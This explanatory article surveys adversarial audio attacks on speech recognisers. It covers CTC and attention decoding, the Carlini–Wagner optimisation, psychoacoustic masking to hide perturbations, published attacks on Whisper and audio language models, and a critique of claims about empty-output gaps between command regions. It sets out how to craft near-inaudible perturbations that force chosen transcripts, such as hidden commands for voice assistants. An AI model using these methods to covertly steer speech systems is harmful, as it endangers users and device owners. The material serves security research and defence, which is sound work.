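# Adversarial audio against speech-to-text systems, and the gaps between their decision regions

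## What does a speech-to-text system decide, and where are the borders between its answers?

A speech-to-text system, or recogniser, is software that turns a sound recording into written words, called the transcript. Engineers call the task automatic speech recognition (ASR), and it is used in dictation, video captions and smart speakers. Since about 2015, security researchers have shown that someone who controls a little of the sound can control the transcript. Their main tool is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. In audio, the attacker adds an extra sound, called the perturbation and usually written δ, to an ordinary recording.

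An attacker who adds δ to a recording is trying to push it across a border, from a region where the recogniser returns what the speaker said to one where it returns something else. Researchers developed this picture for image classifiers, which give every image a label, so one label's region ends where another's begins. Speech may be different. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *PhantomSound* that a commercial speech service can return nothing for a mixture of two commands, and concluded that recordings the service rejects surround each command on all sides. Whether they are right depends partly on which answers are possible, which in turn depends on every stage between the microphone and the text.

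### From sound wave to probabilities

A digital recording is a list of numbers. At the common rate of 16 kHz, each second has 16,000 of them, each a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767 that represents the air pressure at one instant. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical speech input at nearly 100,000 numbers, or about six seconds. By comparison, the small test images in much early work on adversarial examples have 28 × 28 or 32 × 32 pixels.

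Many recognisers start by discarding part of the audio. In the pipeline that Zheng and colleagues describe, a pre-processing step removes frequencies beyond human hearing and any segment whose energy falls below a threshold, so some sound may never reach a neural network.

The software then cuts what remains into short overlapping frames. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the usual figures as 25 milliseconds per frame, with a new frame starting every 10 milliseconds. For each frame, the system measures the energy in a set of frequency bands, often 80 or 128, and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, which roughly matches human hearing, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wider at high ones. Whisper, OpenAI's openly released recogniser, processes audio in 30-second windows, so it starts with 3,000 frames per window,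 which its first layers reduce to 1,500. DeepSpeech, an older open-source system from Mozilla and the target of several early attacks, uses 50 frames per second.

A neural network converts the frames into probabilities for pieces of text, which may be letters or fragments of words. The decoder then uses these probabilities to choose one string as the transcript.

### CTC: one symbol per frame

The frames far outnumber the letters, and nobody has marked which frames belong to which letter. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced a method, CTC for short, that handles this by adding a blank token to the alphabet. The blank, written ε, means "no letter in this frame". For every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter, to the space and to the blank. Picking one symbol per frame produces an alignment, a string as long as the sequence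 of frames.

Two operations, always in the same order, reduce an alignment to text: first merge any run of identical symbols into one, then delete the blanks. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, give the example

a a b ε ε b → a b ε b → abb.

Merging has to come before deleting the blanks, because deleting them first would leave a a b b, which would then merge into "ab". A blank between two identical letters is the only way to write a double letter. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "dinner" comes out as "diner" without one.

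Many alignments reduce to the same text. Three frames reading a a ε and three reading ε a a both give "a". The probability of one alignment is the product of its frame probabilities,

P(A | X) = p₁(a₁) × p₂(a₂) × … × pₙ(aₙ),

where X is the recording and aᵢ the symbol in frame i. The probability of a transcript is the sum of P(A | X) over every alignment A that reduces to it. That sum is enormous. By the count in Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, a 50-letter text with no doubled letters has about 10⁴⁰ alignments over 100 frames. Dynamic programming, which merges partial alignments that have reached the same point, makes the probability of any *given* text cheap to compute. Finding the most probable text among all texts is harder, and systems approximate it.

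Greedy decoding takes the likeliest symbol in each frame and reduces the result. It finds the best alignment, which may not belong to the best transcript. A made-up case with two frames is enough to show the difference. Suppose that in each frame the blank has probability 0.6 and the letter "a" has 0.4:

| Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Probability | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | ε | 0.36 | (empty) |
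| ε | a | 0.24 | a |
| a | ε | 0.24 | a |
| a | a | 0.16 | a |

The greedy decoder picks the top row and returns an empty transcript, although "a" has a total probability of 0.64 and the empty transcript only 0.36. Beam search, the usual alternative, keeps a limited number of promising partial transcripts as it moves through the frames, and adds up the probabilities of alignments that lead to the same transcript. Here it would return "a", even though the sound and the network are the same.

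A known weakness of CTC is that, given the recording, it treats the symbol in each frame as independent of the symbols in the others. Hannun gives the example of a speaker who says "triple A", which could also fairly be transcribed as "AAA". If the first letter is "A", another "A" should become likely and the "r" of "triple" unlikely, but CTC cannot make that adjustment. Engineers therefore often add a language model, which estimates how plausible a string of text is. The beam search then maximises a product of the CTC probability, the language model's probability and a bonus for length. The language model is optional in DeepSpeech, according to its *CTC beam search decoder* page, so two installations of the same network can transcribe the same file differently.

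### Attention decoders: one token after another

The other main design does not output one symbol per frame. An encoder network processes the whole recording, and a decoder network then writes the transcript one token at a time, where a token is a letter or a word fragment. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every possible next token from the encoded audio and the tokens already written. It stops when it produces a special end token. Whisper works this way. Greedy and beam decoding also work here, but an early choice changes the probabilities of everything after it. The end token can come first, in which case the transcript is empty.

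Such a decoder has a built-in language model, because each token depends on the text before it. Jurafsky and Martin credit attention decoders with higher accuracy, and CTC with the ability to start transcribing while the speaker is still talking. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a running comparison of recognisers. By 27 March 2026 its open models had 32 transformer decoders, 12 decoders made from large language models (both kinds write token by token), 26 CTC decoders and 8 transducers, which extend CTC by taking earlier output into account, with hybrids counted twice. The best CTC model ranked only 34th for accuracy on short English clips, but CTC models did better on speed. One from NVIDIA ran at 6,400 times real time, compared with 146 for Whisper Large v3. Findings about CTC systems thus still concern software that people use, though they may not carry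 over to the most accurate recognisers. Outsiders mostly do not know which design commercial services use.

### Regions, borders and the empty string

Let C(x) denote the transcript that the complete system returns for a recording x. The decision region of a transcript t is the set of all recordings with C(x) = t. If the system always returns the same transcript for the same file, every possible recording lies in exactly one region. An online service that is regularly updated meets this condition only between updates. A one-second clip sampled at 16 kHz is a point in a space of 16,000 dimensions, one for each sample, and the decision boundary is where the transcript changes in that space.

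The function C covers the whole pipeline, so the energy threshold, the network, the decoder and the language model all affect where the borders lie. Carlini and Wagner refined a set of adversarial recordings against DeepSpeech with greedy decoding. When they switched to beam search, the borders moved, and the transcripts of the same recordings no longer matched the attacker's phrase exactly, though they often stayed closer to it than to the original phrase.

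An ordinary image classifier has one decision region for each label on a fixed list. It scores every label and returns the one with the highest score, so even a blend of two photographs or a screen of static gets a label. A speech recogniser has, in principle, one region for every string that fits into the recording. DeepSpeech has 28 symbols (26 letters, the space and the blank) and 50 frames per second, which makes 28⁵⁰, or about 10⁷², alignments for a single second of sound. Most of the resulting strings are gibberish, but at least some of their regions are not empty. Carlini and Wagner could make DeepSpeech produce text at the full 50 characters per second, which is faster than anyone speaks.

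A speech-to-text system can produce a huge number of transcripts, and each has its own region, even if it differs from another by a single letter. "Test sentence" and "test sentense" therefore have different regions, although they would count as the same command. Researchers who describe a border between "stop" and "backward" are ignoring the regions of any near misses and fragments that may lie between them. This simplification is reasonable for predicting what a voice assistant will do, but riskier for describing how the regions are arranged.

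The empty string is the only one in the list with no counterpart in ordinary image classification. The set of recordings for which the system returns nothing is the gap, or no-output region. Formally it is a region like any other, and together with the rest it fills the space, but a recording in it produces no text for a user to act on or an attacker to learn from. Two regions are contiguous if they share a border, so that a series of tiny changes can turn a recording in one into a recording in the other without passing through a third. Guo and colleagues hold that the regions of different commands are not contiguous and that the gap separates them.

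Most speech-to-text systems differ from most image classifiers in two ways. They produce open-ended text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and they may return nothing instead of always having to answer. Neither difference comes from working with sound. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) describes an attack on a small audio network whose decisions are structured like an image classifier's. The network sorts one-second clips into single words such as "yes", "no", "stop" and "go", with "silence" and "unknown" as two further labels. Every clip gets one of a dozen labels, and any clip the network cannot place gets "unknown" if the training has worked. An image classifier, conversely, has gaps between its decision regions if its designers make it withhold any label with a low score.

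### What an attacker wants and what an attacker can observe

An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcript is wrong in any way, so that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) when the system transcribed x correctly. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x + δ) = t, where t is a transcript the attacker chose beforehand. Both limit the size of δ, since otherwise the attacker could replace the recording. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" gains the attacker very little. An empty transcript can count as an untargeted success because it is wrong, or as a targeted success if the attacker chose it to keep a conversation out of the record. It is a failure if the attacker's target is "open the door".

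How hard the job is depends on what the attacker can observe:

- With **white-box** access the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how each sample of the recording affects the output.
- With **score-based** access the attacker cannot see inside, but gets the model's confidence scores and can watch them rise or fall as the sound changes.
- With **decision-only** access the attacker gets the final transcript and nothing more.

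Guo and colleagues call score-based access "grey-box" and keep "black-box" for decision-only access, while Zheng and colleagues call both "black-box". An attacker without the parameters has to learn by querying the system. In each query, the attacker submits one recording and sees what the system returns.

The company that runs the service largely decides how much access an attacker has. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used a Google interface that returned up to five candidate transcripts, a confidence value for each, and an error if it could not transcribe the audio. By 2021, according to Zheng and colleagues, services such as Alibaba's and iFlytek's returned only the final text. An attacker who sees scores may still notice progress while the transcript stays the same. An attacker with decision-only access has only the transcript to go on, and in the gap between decision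 regions the service returns none.

### How faint, and how wrong

Decibels measure ratios on a logarithmic scale. For amplitude, the height of the wave, the formula is 20 × log₁₀(ratio). Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of the perturbation with the loudest sample of the original recording. The perturbation is quieter, so their figures are negative, and a lower figure means a fainter perturbation. Their first targeted attack needed −31 dB on average, which means the perturbation's peak was about 1/35 of the original's (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028). Making the system return nothing took less than −45 dB, or below about 1/178. If the speech peaks at a sample value of 10,000, the first perturbation peaks at about 280 and the second below about 56.

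Most other work uses the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares average power over the whole clip: 10 × log₁₀(power of the original ÷ power of the perturbation). The sign is reversed from that of the peak figures, so a higher SNR means a fainter perturbation. Zheng and colleagues report an average of 14.23 dB for their attacks on commercial services, which puts the perturbation's typical amplitude at about a fifth of the recording's. Dropping the minus sign from a peak figure does not convert it to SNR, because speech has high peaks relative to its average and a steady hiss does not. Neither number directly measures what a listener will notice.

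The standard measure for transcripts is an error rate, which is the number of insertions, substitutions and deletions needed to turn the returned transcript into the correct one, divided by the length of the correct one. The word error rate counts words, and the character error rate counts characters. "Test sentense" for "test sentence" has one wrong character in thirteen, a character error rate of about 8%, but one wrong word in two, a word error rate of 50%. An empty transcript scores 100% because every character is missing. A wrong sentence of similar length can score about the same, and a longer one can score more because there is no limit on the number of extra words or characters. A high error rate alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an attack made the system write something false or nothing at all.

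### Where these attacks came from

The first attacks of this family made commands hard for people to understand but still recognisable to the machine. Vaidya and colleagues (2015) extracted from a spoken command roughly the features that a recogniser uses and rebuilt a sound from those features alone, which removed much of what human listeners rely on. A year later, *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on two phones, with the commands 15 dB louder than the background noise. The phones recognised a garbled "OK Google" in 95% of trials and human listeners in 22%, but for "call 911" the figures were 40% for the phones and 94% for people. Listeners may well wonder about such strange noises, and in 2017 and 2018 researchers turned to recordings that still sound like ordinary speech. According to Carlini and Wagner, the 2017 attack Houdini could reach only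 phrases that sounded similar to the original. Alzantot and colleagues changed only the eight lowest bits of some of the 16-bit samples in one-word clips. Using only the network's scores, they got the label they wanted in 87% of attempts, while people in a listening test still gave the original word 89% of the time. Carlini and Wagner then extended such attacks to open-ended transcription. With white-box access to DeepSpeech, they could alter each test recording to produce any of the phrases they had picked for it.

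## How can a faint perturbation change a whole transcript?

A faint perturbation can do so much because it changes every sample of the recording at once, each in the direction that helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker has white-box access and measures progress with a loss, a number that falls as the recogniser's output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The gradient gᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes when sample i goes up. For very small changes, the total effect on the loss is about

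g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

If no sample may move by more than ε, the attacker changes the loss most by moving each one by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient. The samples' contributions then all have the same sign, and the loss changes by ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). Random noise of the same size produces contributions of both signs, which mostly cancel. If the gradients are all about equally large, the calculated perturbation has roughly √n times the effect of the random one, or about 126 times for a one-second clip with 16,000 samples.

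The sum is an approximation that holds only for tiny changes. Carlini and Wagner tried moving every sample once in the direction of its gradient, which is called the fast gradient sign method. This could make DeepSpeech output a wrong transcript, but not a phrase they had chosen. To produce a chosen phrase, they needed thousands of small steps and computed a new gradient after each.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

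The attacker wants to find the smallest perturbation δ for which the transcript C(x + δ) equals the target t. Gradients don't help with the problem in this form, because a transcript changes in jumps. Changing a sample slightly usually leaves the text unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which direction to move in.

Carlini and Wagner therefore replaced the condition with the CTC loss, −log P(t | x + δ), where P is the target's CTC probability. The loss changes smoothly with the sound. Engineers use the same loss to train CTC recognisers, adjusting the network until it fits the recordings, whereas the attack keeps the network fixed and adjusts the recording.

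A gap between two commands hinders an attacker who can compute the CTC loss much less than one who sees only transcripts, because the loss has a value even when the transcript is empty.

The measure of size causes a second difficulty. Carlini and Wagner wanted a low peak, but the peak depends only on the loudest sample. Pushing that sample down makes another one the loudest, and the optimisation tends to swing back and forth without settling. They got around this by minimising the sum of squares, to which every sample contributes, and putting a separate cap on the peak:

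minimise |δ|² + c × CTC-loss(x + δ, t), subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ.

Here dBₓ(δ) is the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's, τ is the cap, and c sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying quiet. The procedure is then:

1. Start with a high cap and take gradient steps until the system returns the target.
2. Lower the cap and continue from the perturbation already found.
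3. Repeat until the optimiser finds no solution under the new cap, and keep the last one that worked.

The gradients run through the whole system, from the CTC loss back through the network and the frequency analysis to the individual samples.

Carlini and Wagner tested this on the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech. For each clip, they picked ten wrong transcripts at random, excluding any too long for the clip. A single misspelling counted as failure. The attack succeeded for every pair of clip and transcript, with a mean perturbation level of −31 dB. However, 95% of the perturbations were between −15 and −45 dB, and at −15 dB a perturbation's peak amplitude is more than a sixth of the speech's. Each example took about an hour on one graphics card, or a few minutes on average when the card processed ten at once.

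Carlini and Wagner found that each extra character in the target transcript required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while longer original recordings were easier to attack. They partly explain the second effect by another finding, that silencing speech takes less perturbation than creating it. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can suppress the unwanted ones and keep those that nearly fit the target.

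### A fainter perturbation for a simpler decoder

The −31 dB figure is only an upper limit on how loud the perturbation has to be, because the CTC loss can keep falling after the transcript is right. In the two-frame example above, "a" has a probability of 0.64 and beam search returns it, but the loss is still −ln 0.64 ≈ 0.45, so an optimiser would go on changing the sound. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the system already returns "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but minimising the CTC loss also makes the "A" more like an "A".

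Their second loss stops at the point where a frame is good enough. For a frame in which the attacker wants symbol t, it is

ℓ(y, t) = max( max over t′ ≠ t of yₜ′ − yₜ , 0 ),

where yₜ is the network's score for t. The loss is positive while some other symbol leads and zero once t leads. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise the wanted symbol for leading. Its text describes the version given here.)

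To use this loss, the attacker must know which symbol belongs in which frame, and there are far too many alignments to try them all. Carlini and Wagner ran the CTC attack, read off the alignment it produced, and then refined the perturbation with that alignment fixed. They also gave each frame its own weight cᵢ, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single weight would have to be large enough for the hardest. The mean distortion fell to −38 dB, a level at which the perturbation's peak amplitude is about 1/79 of the original audio's.

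This result holds only for greedy decoding. In the two-frame example, if the attacker's target is the empty transcript, the second loss is already zero because the blank leads 0.6 to 0.4 in both frames. A greedy decoder returns the empty transcript, but beam search still returns "a". The attack stops when the right symbol is barely ahead in every frame, which is enough only for a decoder that decodes each frame separately. So the −38 dB perturbations are fainter, but they meet an easier condition than making the system write t.

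Harder attacks need louder perturbations. Producing text at DeepSpeech's limit of 50 characters per second required a perturbation of −18 dB on average, which means its peak was about an eighth of the original audio's. At that rate every frame must hold a character, so only one alignment is possible and the second loss can be used without a first stage. Starting from five-second clips of classical music instead of speech required a perturbation of −20 dB and 20,000 steps, four times the limit for speech.

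### Hiding a sound behind a louder one

A perturbation at −31 dB is quiet but audible. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues played single clips to online listeners and asked whether they heard background noise. For examples made with the Carlini–Wagner method, 66% said yes, compared with 19% for untouched recordings. The method spreads its noise evenly over the clip, so nothing covers it in the pauses.

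Masking is the failure to hear a quiet sound near a louder one. A loud tone at 1 kHz raises the hearing threshold at neighbouring frequencies, and a sound below the raised threshold goes unnoticed even if it would be audible alone. MP3 encoders discard such sounds to make files smaller. An attacker can add a perturbation that stays below the same threshold.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses the hearing thresholds from the MP3 standard to hide an attack on Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of speech. The thresholds limit the perturbation at every frequency and moment. At each step, the attack scales down the gradient where the perturbation is close to the limit, so most of the change goes where the original sound masks it. A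 parameter λ lets the perturbation exceed the thresholds by a set number of decibels.

Staying under the thresholds makes the attack harder. The error rates here compare Kaldi's output with the attacker's text, so a lower rate is better for the attacker. After 1,000 steps on speech clips, the rate was 1.8% without any thresholds, 5% with an allowance of 40 dB, 77% with 10 dB, and 129% with no allowance. More steps help a good deal. In a separate test with up to 5,000 steps and randomly paired clips and texts, the attack failed in only 2 to 9 of 100 attempts, depending on the setting. Fitting the target's sounds to the best moments in the clip, instead of spacing them evenly, cut the error rate from 64% to 36% with an allowance of 20 dB and 500 steps, and made the perturbation less audible.

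In a soundproof room, 22 listeners typed out what they heard. They made errors in 12.59% of the words in the original clips and 12.61% in the altered ones, and nobody understood a hidden command. In a second test, listeners compared versions of the same clip side by side and rated those made with thresholds clearly higher than those made without, though usually lower than the original.

The same experiments suggest that SNR may be an unreliable measure of audibility. The perturbations with no allowance were stronger (19.4 dB SNR) than those with a 20 dB allowance (21.8 dB SNR). Listeners still rated the stronger ones slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

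Schönherr and colleagues disagree with Carlini and Wagner about whether existing speech helps the attacker. Schönherr and colleagues found commands easier to hide in music than in speech when attacking Kaldi, and they suggest that an attacker who starts from speech must first obscure the words already there. Carlini and Wagner found that music needed a louder perturbation than speech when attacking DeepSpeech. However, they measured the perturbation's peak, while Schönherr and colleagues measured its audible excess over a threshold, and loud music can cover a larger perturbation. Neither team tested the other's recogniser, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is real.

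Qin and colleagues applied masking to Lingvo, a recogniser with an attention decoder. They minimised

network loss + α × masking loss,

where the masking loss is the average, over all frequency bands, of the amount by which the perturbation exceeds the threshold. Bands below the threshold count as zero. Minimising both from the start did not work well, because a large perturbation is hard to push under the thresholds while it also has to fool the network. They therefore split the attack in two. The first stage finds a small perturbation under a falling cap, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The second drops the cap and moves the sound to where the speech hides it, raising α while the attack works and lowering it when it fails.

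The system transcribed all 1,000 adversarial examples as exactly the sentence the attackers chose, but it got only 58.6% of sentences entirely right on unaltered recordings. When listeners heard one clip on its own, 23% reported noise, statistically indistinguishable from the 19% for unaltered clips. When they heard both versions side by side, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker would normally play only the altered version, so the first test is closer to real use.

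In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) repeated the masking attack on DeepSpeech 2, a CTC system, and on a newer transformer with an attention decoder. Measured against the attacker's text, the transcripts had error rates of 5.1% and 4.0%, so the design of the decoder made little difference. Masking was still in use in 2025, when *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* described perturbations that stayed under the masking thresholds and made four noise-removal networks output unintelligible sound.

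### Whisper and other current recognisers

Those recognisers are old, and none was trained on anything like as much speech as Whisper. Whisper copes well with ordinary noise, and since its weights are public, everyone has white-box access to it. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether its tolerance of noise carries over to calculated perturbations. For the untargeted attack they used projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the recording in the direction that makes the correct transcript less likely and shrinks the perturbation whenever it exceeds a size limit. For the targeted attack they adapted the Carlini–Wagner method and tried to make Whisper write "OK Google, browse to evil.com". These are the results for the multilingual models on read English:

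| Whisper model | Word error rate, clean | White noise at 0 dB SNR | PGD at 35 dB SNR | Target reached | Mean SNR of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 5.8% | 93.2% | 103% | 14 of 17 | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 77.9% | 90.3% | 13 of 17 | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 75.4% | 9 of 17 | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 49.5% | 11 of 17 | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 45.3% | 14 of 17 | 26.6 dB |

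At 0 dB, the white noise is as powerful as the speech. At 35 dB, the calculated perturbation has about 1/3,200 of the speech's power, yet it caused more errors than the noise did in every model. Larger models made fewer errors, but even the largest got nearly half the words wrong. The targeted figures are less reliable because, with 17 clips per model, the differences between sizes may be chance. It is also unclear why the averages for the medium and large models are below 30 dB, when the paper says that only perturbations above 30 dB count as successes.

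The Carlini–Wagner attack did not work well on Whisper at first. Olivier and Raj found that the first token was particularly hard to change, and they solved the problem by doubling its weight in the loss. That fits an attention decoder, where the rest of the target becomes easier to reach once the first token is in place.

Whisper's multilingual models also have a weak point that DeepSpeech lacks, because they guess the language before transcribing if nobody specifies it. Olivier and Raj attacked only that guess, with 30 steps at 45 dB. On Armenian and Lithuanian speech, the medium model's error rate rose above 100%, and its output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of the real language and the false one. A single fixed perturbation at almost 40 dB, added to any recording, raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points.

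Newer models are still vulnerable. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) ran an untargeted white-box attack at 27 dB on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic recordings. They tested Whisper-medium, Whisper-large-v3-turbo and two large CTC models, wav2vec 2.0 XLSR and MMS-1B. The word error rate rose above 100% in all twelve combinations of model and language. For Whisper-large-v3-turbo, it rose from 13.4% to 128% in Polish and from 16.9% to 158.6% in Portuguese. These rates are much higher than those for English in the table, but the perturbation has over six times the power and the clean error rates were also higher. Training on adversarial examples helped only partly. Error rates were still between 54% and 70% when the attack used the trained models' own gradients.

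*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) gives a rule of thumb for how faint a perturbation is: noise at 20 dB does not disturb comprehension, and noise at 30 to 40 dB is roughly imperceptible. Nafez and colleagues describe noise at 27 dB as a steady hiss that a listener may notice in the pauses between words. On automatic measures, its intelligibility scores 0.97 out of 1, but its sound quality scores only 3.0, where the maximum is 4.5.

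An average error rate of 128% means that the model often wrote words that were not there. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example of such output. Its attack targets speech tokenizers, networks that turn sound into discrete codes, but it also affects ordinary recognisers. The speaker says "roaming endlessly around the park she wants to go home". Under attack, Whisper Large writes something about olympics and a free world, then "have fun watching people?" three times, an error rate of 250%. Random noise changed one word in the same sentence, "roaming" to "blooming".

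In 2018, Carlini and Wagner left open whether one fixed perturbation could turn any recording into a chosen phrase. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) reports such a perturbation for Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, with average success rates between 72.8% and 92.6%. The attacker needs gradients only from the encoder, the part that processes the audio. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes targeted adversarial examples made for playback through a loudspeaker.

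### Attacking a sentence before the speaker has finished it

Most of these attacks need the complete recording before they can start. To disrupt the transcription of live speech, an attacker has to choose the perturbation before the words are spoken. Using one fixed perturbation for all speech avoids this problem, but that perturbation cannot be tailored to each sentence.

Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, tried to make up for the missing audio with a language model. Their system transcribes the first one to four seconds with the target recogniser, then uses Llama 3 8B to predict the next words. A small generator network takes the audio so far, the transcript and the prediction, and produces a perturbation for a three-second window. Training the generator uses the recogniser's gradients, so the attackers need white-box access. During the attack, the generator runs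 once per perturbation, without any optimisation.

The target was wav2vec 2.0, a CTC model, and the perturbations had an SNR of 20 dB, so they were much louder than those in the Whisper tests. After one second of listening and with no delay, the error rate over the whole test set rose from 2.05% to 35.63%. The error rate was 15.15% with the same generator without any text, 17.37% with a fixed perturbation, and 12.23% with a reimplementation of the best earlier live attack.

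The headline figure is for a perturbation that is ready instantly, but the system needs about 0.6 seconds to produce one. With delays of half a second or a second, the error rates ranged from 11% to 21%. The average over those eight settings was 18.1% for the generator with text and 15.6% for the one without, so the text still helps, but by 2.5 points instead of 20.

It is also unclear why the language model's forecast helps. When Xie and colleagues replaced it with the recogniser's transcript of the words actually spoken in the window, the error rate in the best setting fell to 23.53%. They conclude that the generator benefits from a text input, and that the forecast need not be correct. That weakens the idea that the attack works by anticipating the speaker. Another reason to treat their comparison with PGD cautiously is that PGD reached only 17.01%, even though it had the whole recording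 and the correct transcript. With that much more information, it should have done at least as well as the generator, so the PGD run probably stopped far short of the best perturbation.

The perturbations trained on wav2vec 2.0 partly transferred to HuBERT, another CTC model, where the error rate reached 19%. They had almost no effect on Whisper-small, where the error rate stayed within about 1.5 points of its usual 4%. Olivier and Raj showed, however, that Whisper is vulnerable to perturbations calculated on Whisper itself.

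## What happens when two spoken commands are mixed?

How a speech-to-text system responds to a mix of two commands mattered a great deal to Guo and colleagues, who were planning an attack on commercial services that return only a transcript. An attacker who can compute gradients doesn't need this information. The methods they could borrow came from work on images. Such a method starts from a picture of a dog, blends in more and more of a cat, and looks for the point where the label changes, which works only if the model gives every blend some label.

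Guo and colleagues merged a cat and a dog into one picture and sent it to Google's image service, which returned "cat" at 89% and "dog" at 11%. They then mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward" and sent the result to Google's speech service, which returned nothing. They concluded from these two tests that every voice command has its own closed boundary and that the service rejects everything between them "due to ambiguity". They also say that when an attacker adds random noise to "stop", the transcript stays "stop" while the noise is faint, but the service returns nothing once the noise is loud enough.

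This is thin evidence for a claim about all commands and everything between them. Guo and colleagues mention "failed attempts" in the plural, but they name only one pair, "stop" and "backward", and one service, Google's. They don't say how loud each word was or whether the two started together, and they didn't try a series of mixing ratios.

A later check in the same paper shows that the result depends on the service. Guo and colleagues compared how readily four commercial services reject requests. Google's was the most sensitive and returned nothing for unclear input, while Amazon Transcribe returned text for every input. They don't report rejection rates or place Microsoft's and IBM's services on the scale. Their untargeted attack took an average of 345 queries against Google, 314 against IBM, 251 against Microsoft and 215 against Amazon, which loosely fits the comparison. Blank replies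 could explain part of that spread, but the services differ in many other ways. Two versions of DeepSpeech also returned empty transcripts for the noisy recordings in a search that starts from random noise, so the search made no progress.

### Islands, neighbours and the sea

"Non-contiguous" can mean several things, which are easier to distinguish on a map. Two regions may not share a border, as with Portugal and France, which have Spain between them. A single region may be in separate pieces, as with the United States, where Canada lies between Alaska and the other mainland states. Some space may also belong to no region, as the sea belongs to no country.

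The same three statements can be made about transcripts:

- The regions of "stop" and "backward" do not touch (they are non-contiguous).
- The region of "stop" is in several pieces (it is disconnected).
- Some recordings produce an empty transcript (there is sea on the map).

None of these three statements implies another. Guo and colleagues hold a strong form of the first, that every command's region is completely surrounded by audio that produces no transcript. Google's blank reply to their mixture establishes only the third statement, and only for its service at the time. A system can return blanks for many inputs and still have commands whose regions border each other.

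The holes in the map also disappear if the empty string counts as an answer. Write R(t) for the region of transcript t and ∅ for the empty string. Then

all recordings = R(∅) ∪ R("stop") ∪ R("backward") ∪ …

The boundary of "stop" is then an ordinary boundary, with R(∅) on the other side wherever the two regions meet. The arrangement of regions that Guo and colleagues describe would still be unusual, because R(∅) would touch every command's region and no two commands' regions would touch each other.

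Counting the empty string this way makes the claim easier to test, because a single border between two commands would refute it. The untargeted attacks give some reason to expect such borders. With small perturbations, Guo and colleagues got Google's service to return "damn", "done" and "does" for "down", so the regions of other words lie close by. But they don't report what the service returned for audio between the original and perturbed versions, so a thin gap could still separate "down" from "done".

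### A sweep from one word to the other

The obvious experiment is to change the mixture gradually. Take two recordings of equal loudness and length, and submit

x(α) = (1 − α) × "stop" + α × "backward"

for values of α from 0 to 1. The level of "backward" relative to "stop" is 20 × log₁₀(α ÷ (1 − α)) decibels, which is 0 dB at the midpoint. The table shows four results that such a sweep might give. All of them are invented for illustration.

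| α | Level of "backward" relative to "stop" | Gap | Direct border | Other words | Broken up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absent | stop | stop | stop | stop |
| 0.2 | −12 dB | stop | stop | stop | (empty) |
| 0.4 | −3.5 dB | (empty) | stop | stop work | stop |
| 0.5 | 0 dB | (empty) | backward | stop back | (empty) |
| 0.6 | +3.5 dB | (empty) | backward | back | (empty) |
| 0.8 | +12 dB | backward | backward | backward | backward |
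| 1 | "stop" absent | backward | backward | backward | backward |

The "Gap" column shows what Guo and colleagues would predict. The results in the "Direct border" column would contradict that prediction if a closer search between 0.4 and 0.5 found no gap. If the speech peaks around 10,000, repeatedly halving that interval takes about a dozen queries to reach two mixtures that differ by no more than roughly one unit in any sample. If one of those mixtures still gives "stop" and the other "backward", the regions are as close to touching as digital audio allows.

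In the "Other words" column, "stop" and "backward" don't touch because the system returns other words between them, and it rejects none of the mixes. In the "Broken up" column, "stop" appears on both sides of a blank reply. This suggests that the region for "stop" is disconnected but doesn't prove it, because the two pieces could join somewhere off the line.

A single blank transcript at one unstated mixing ratio is consistent with both the "Gap" and "Broken up" columns. It is also consistent with a sweep that produces "stop", "top", blank, "back" and "backward" in that order, where "top" and "back" separate the two commands from the gap.

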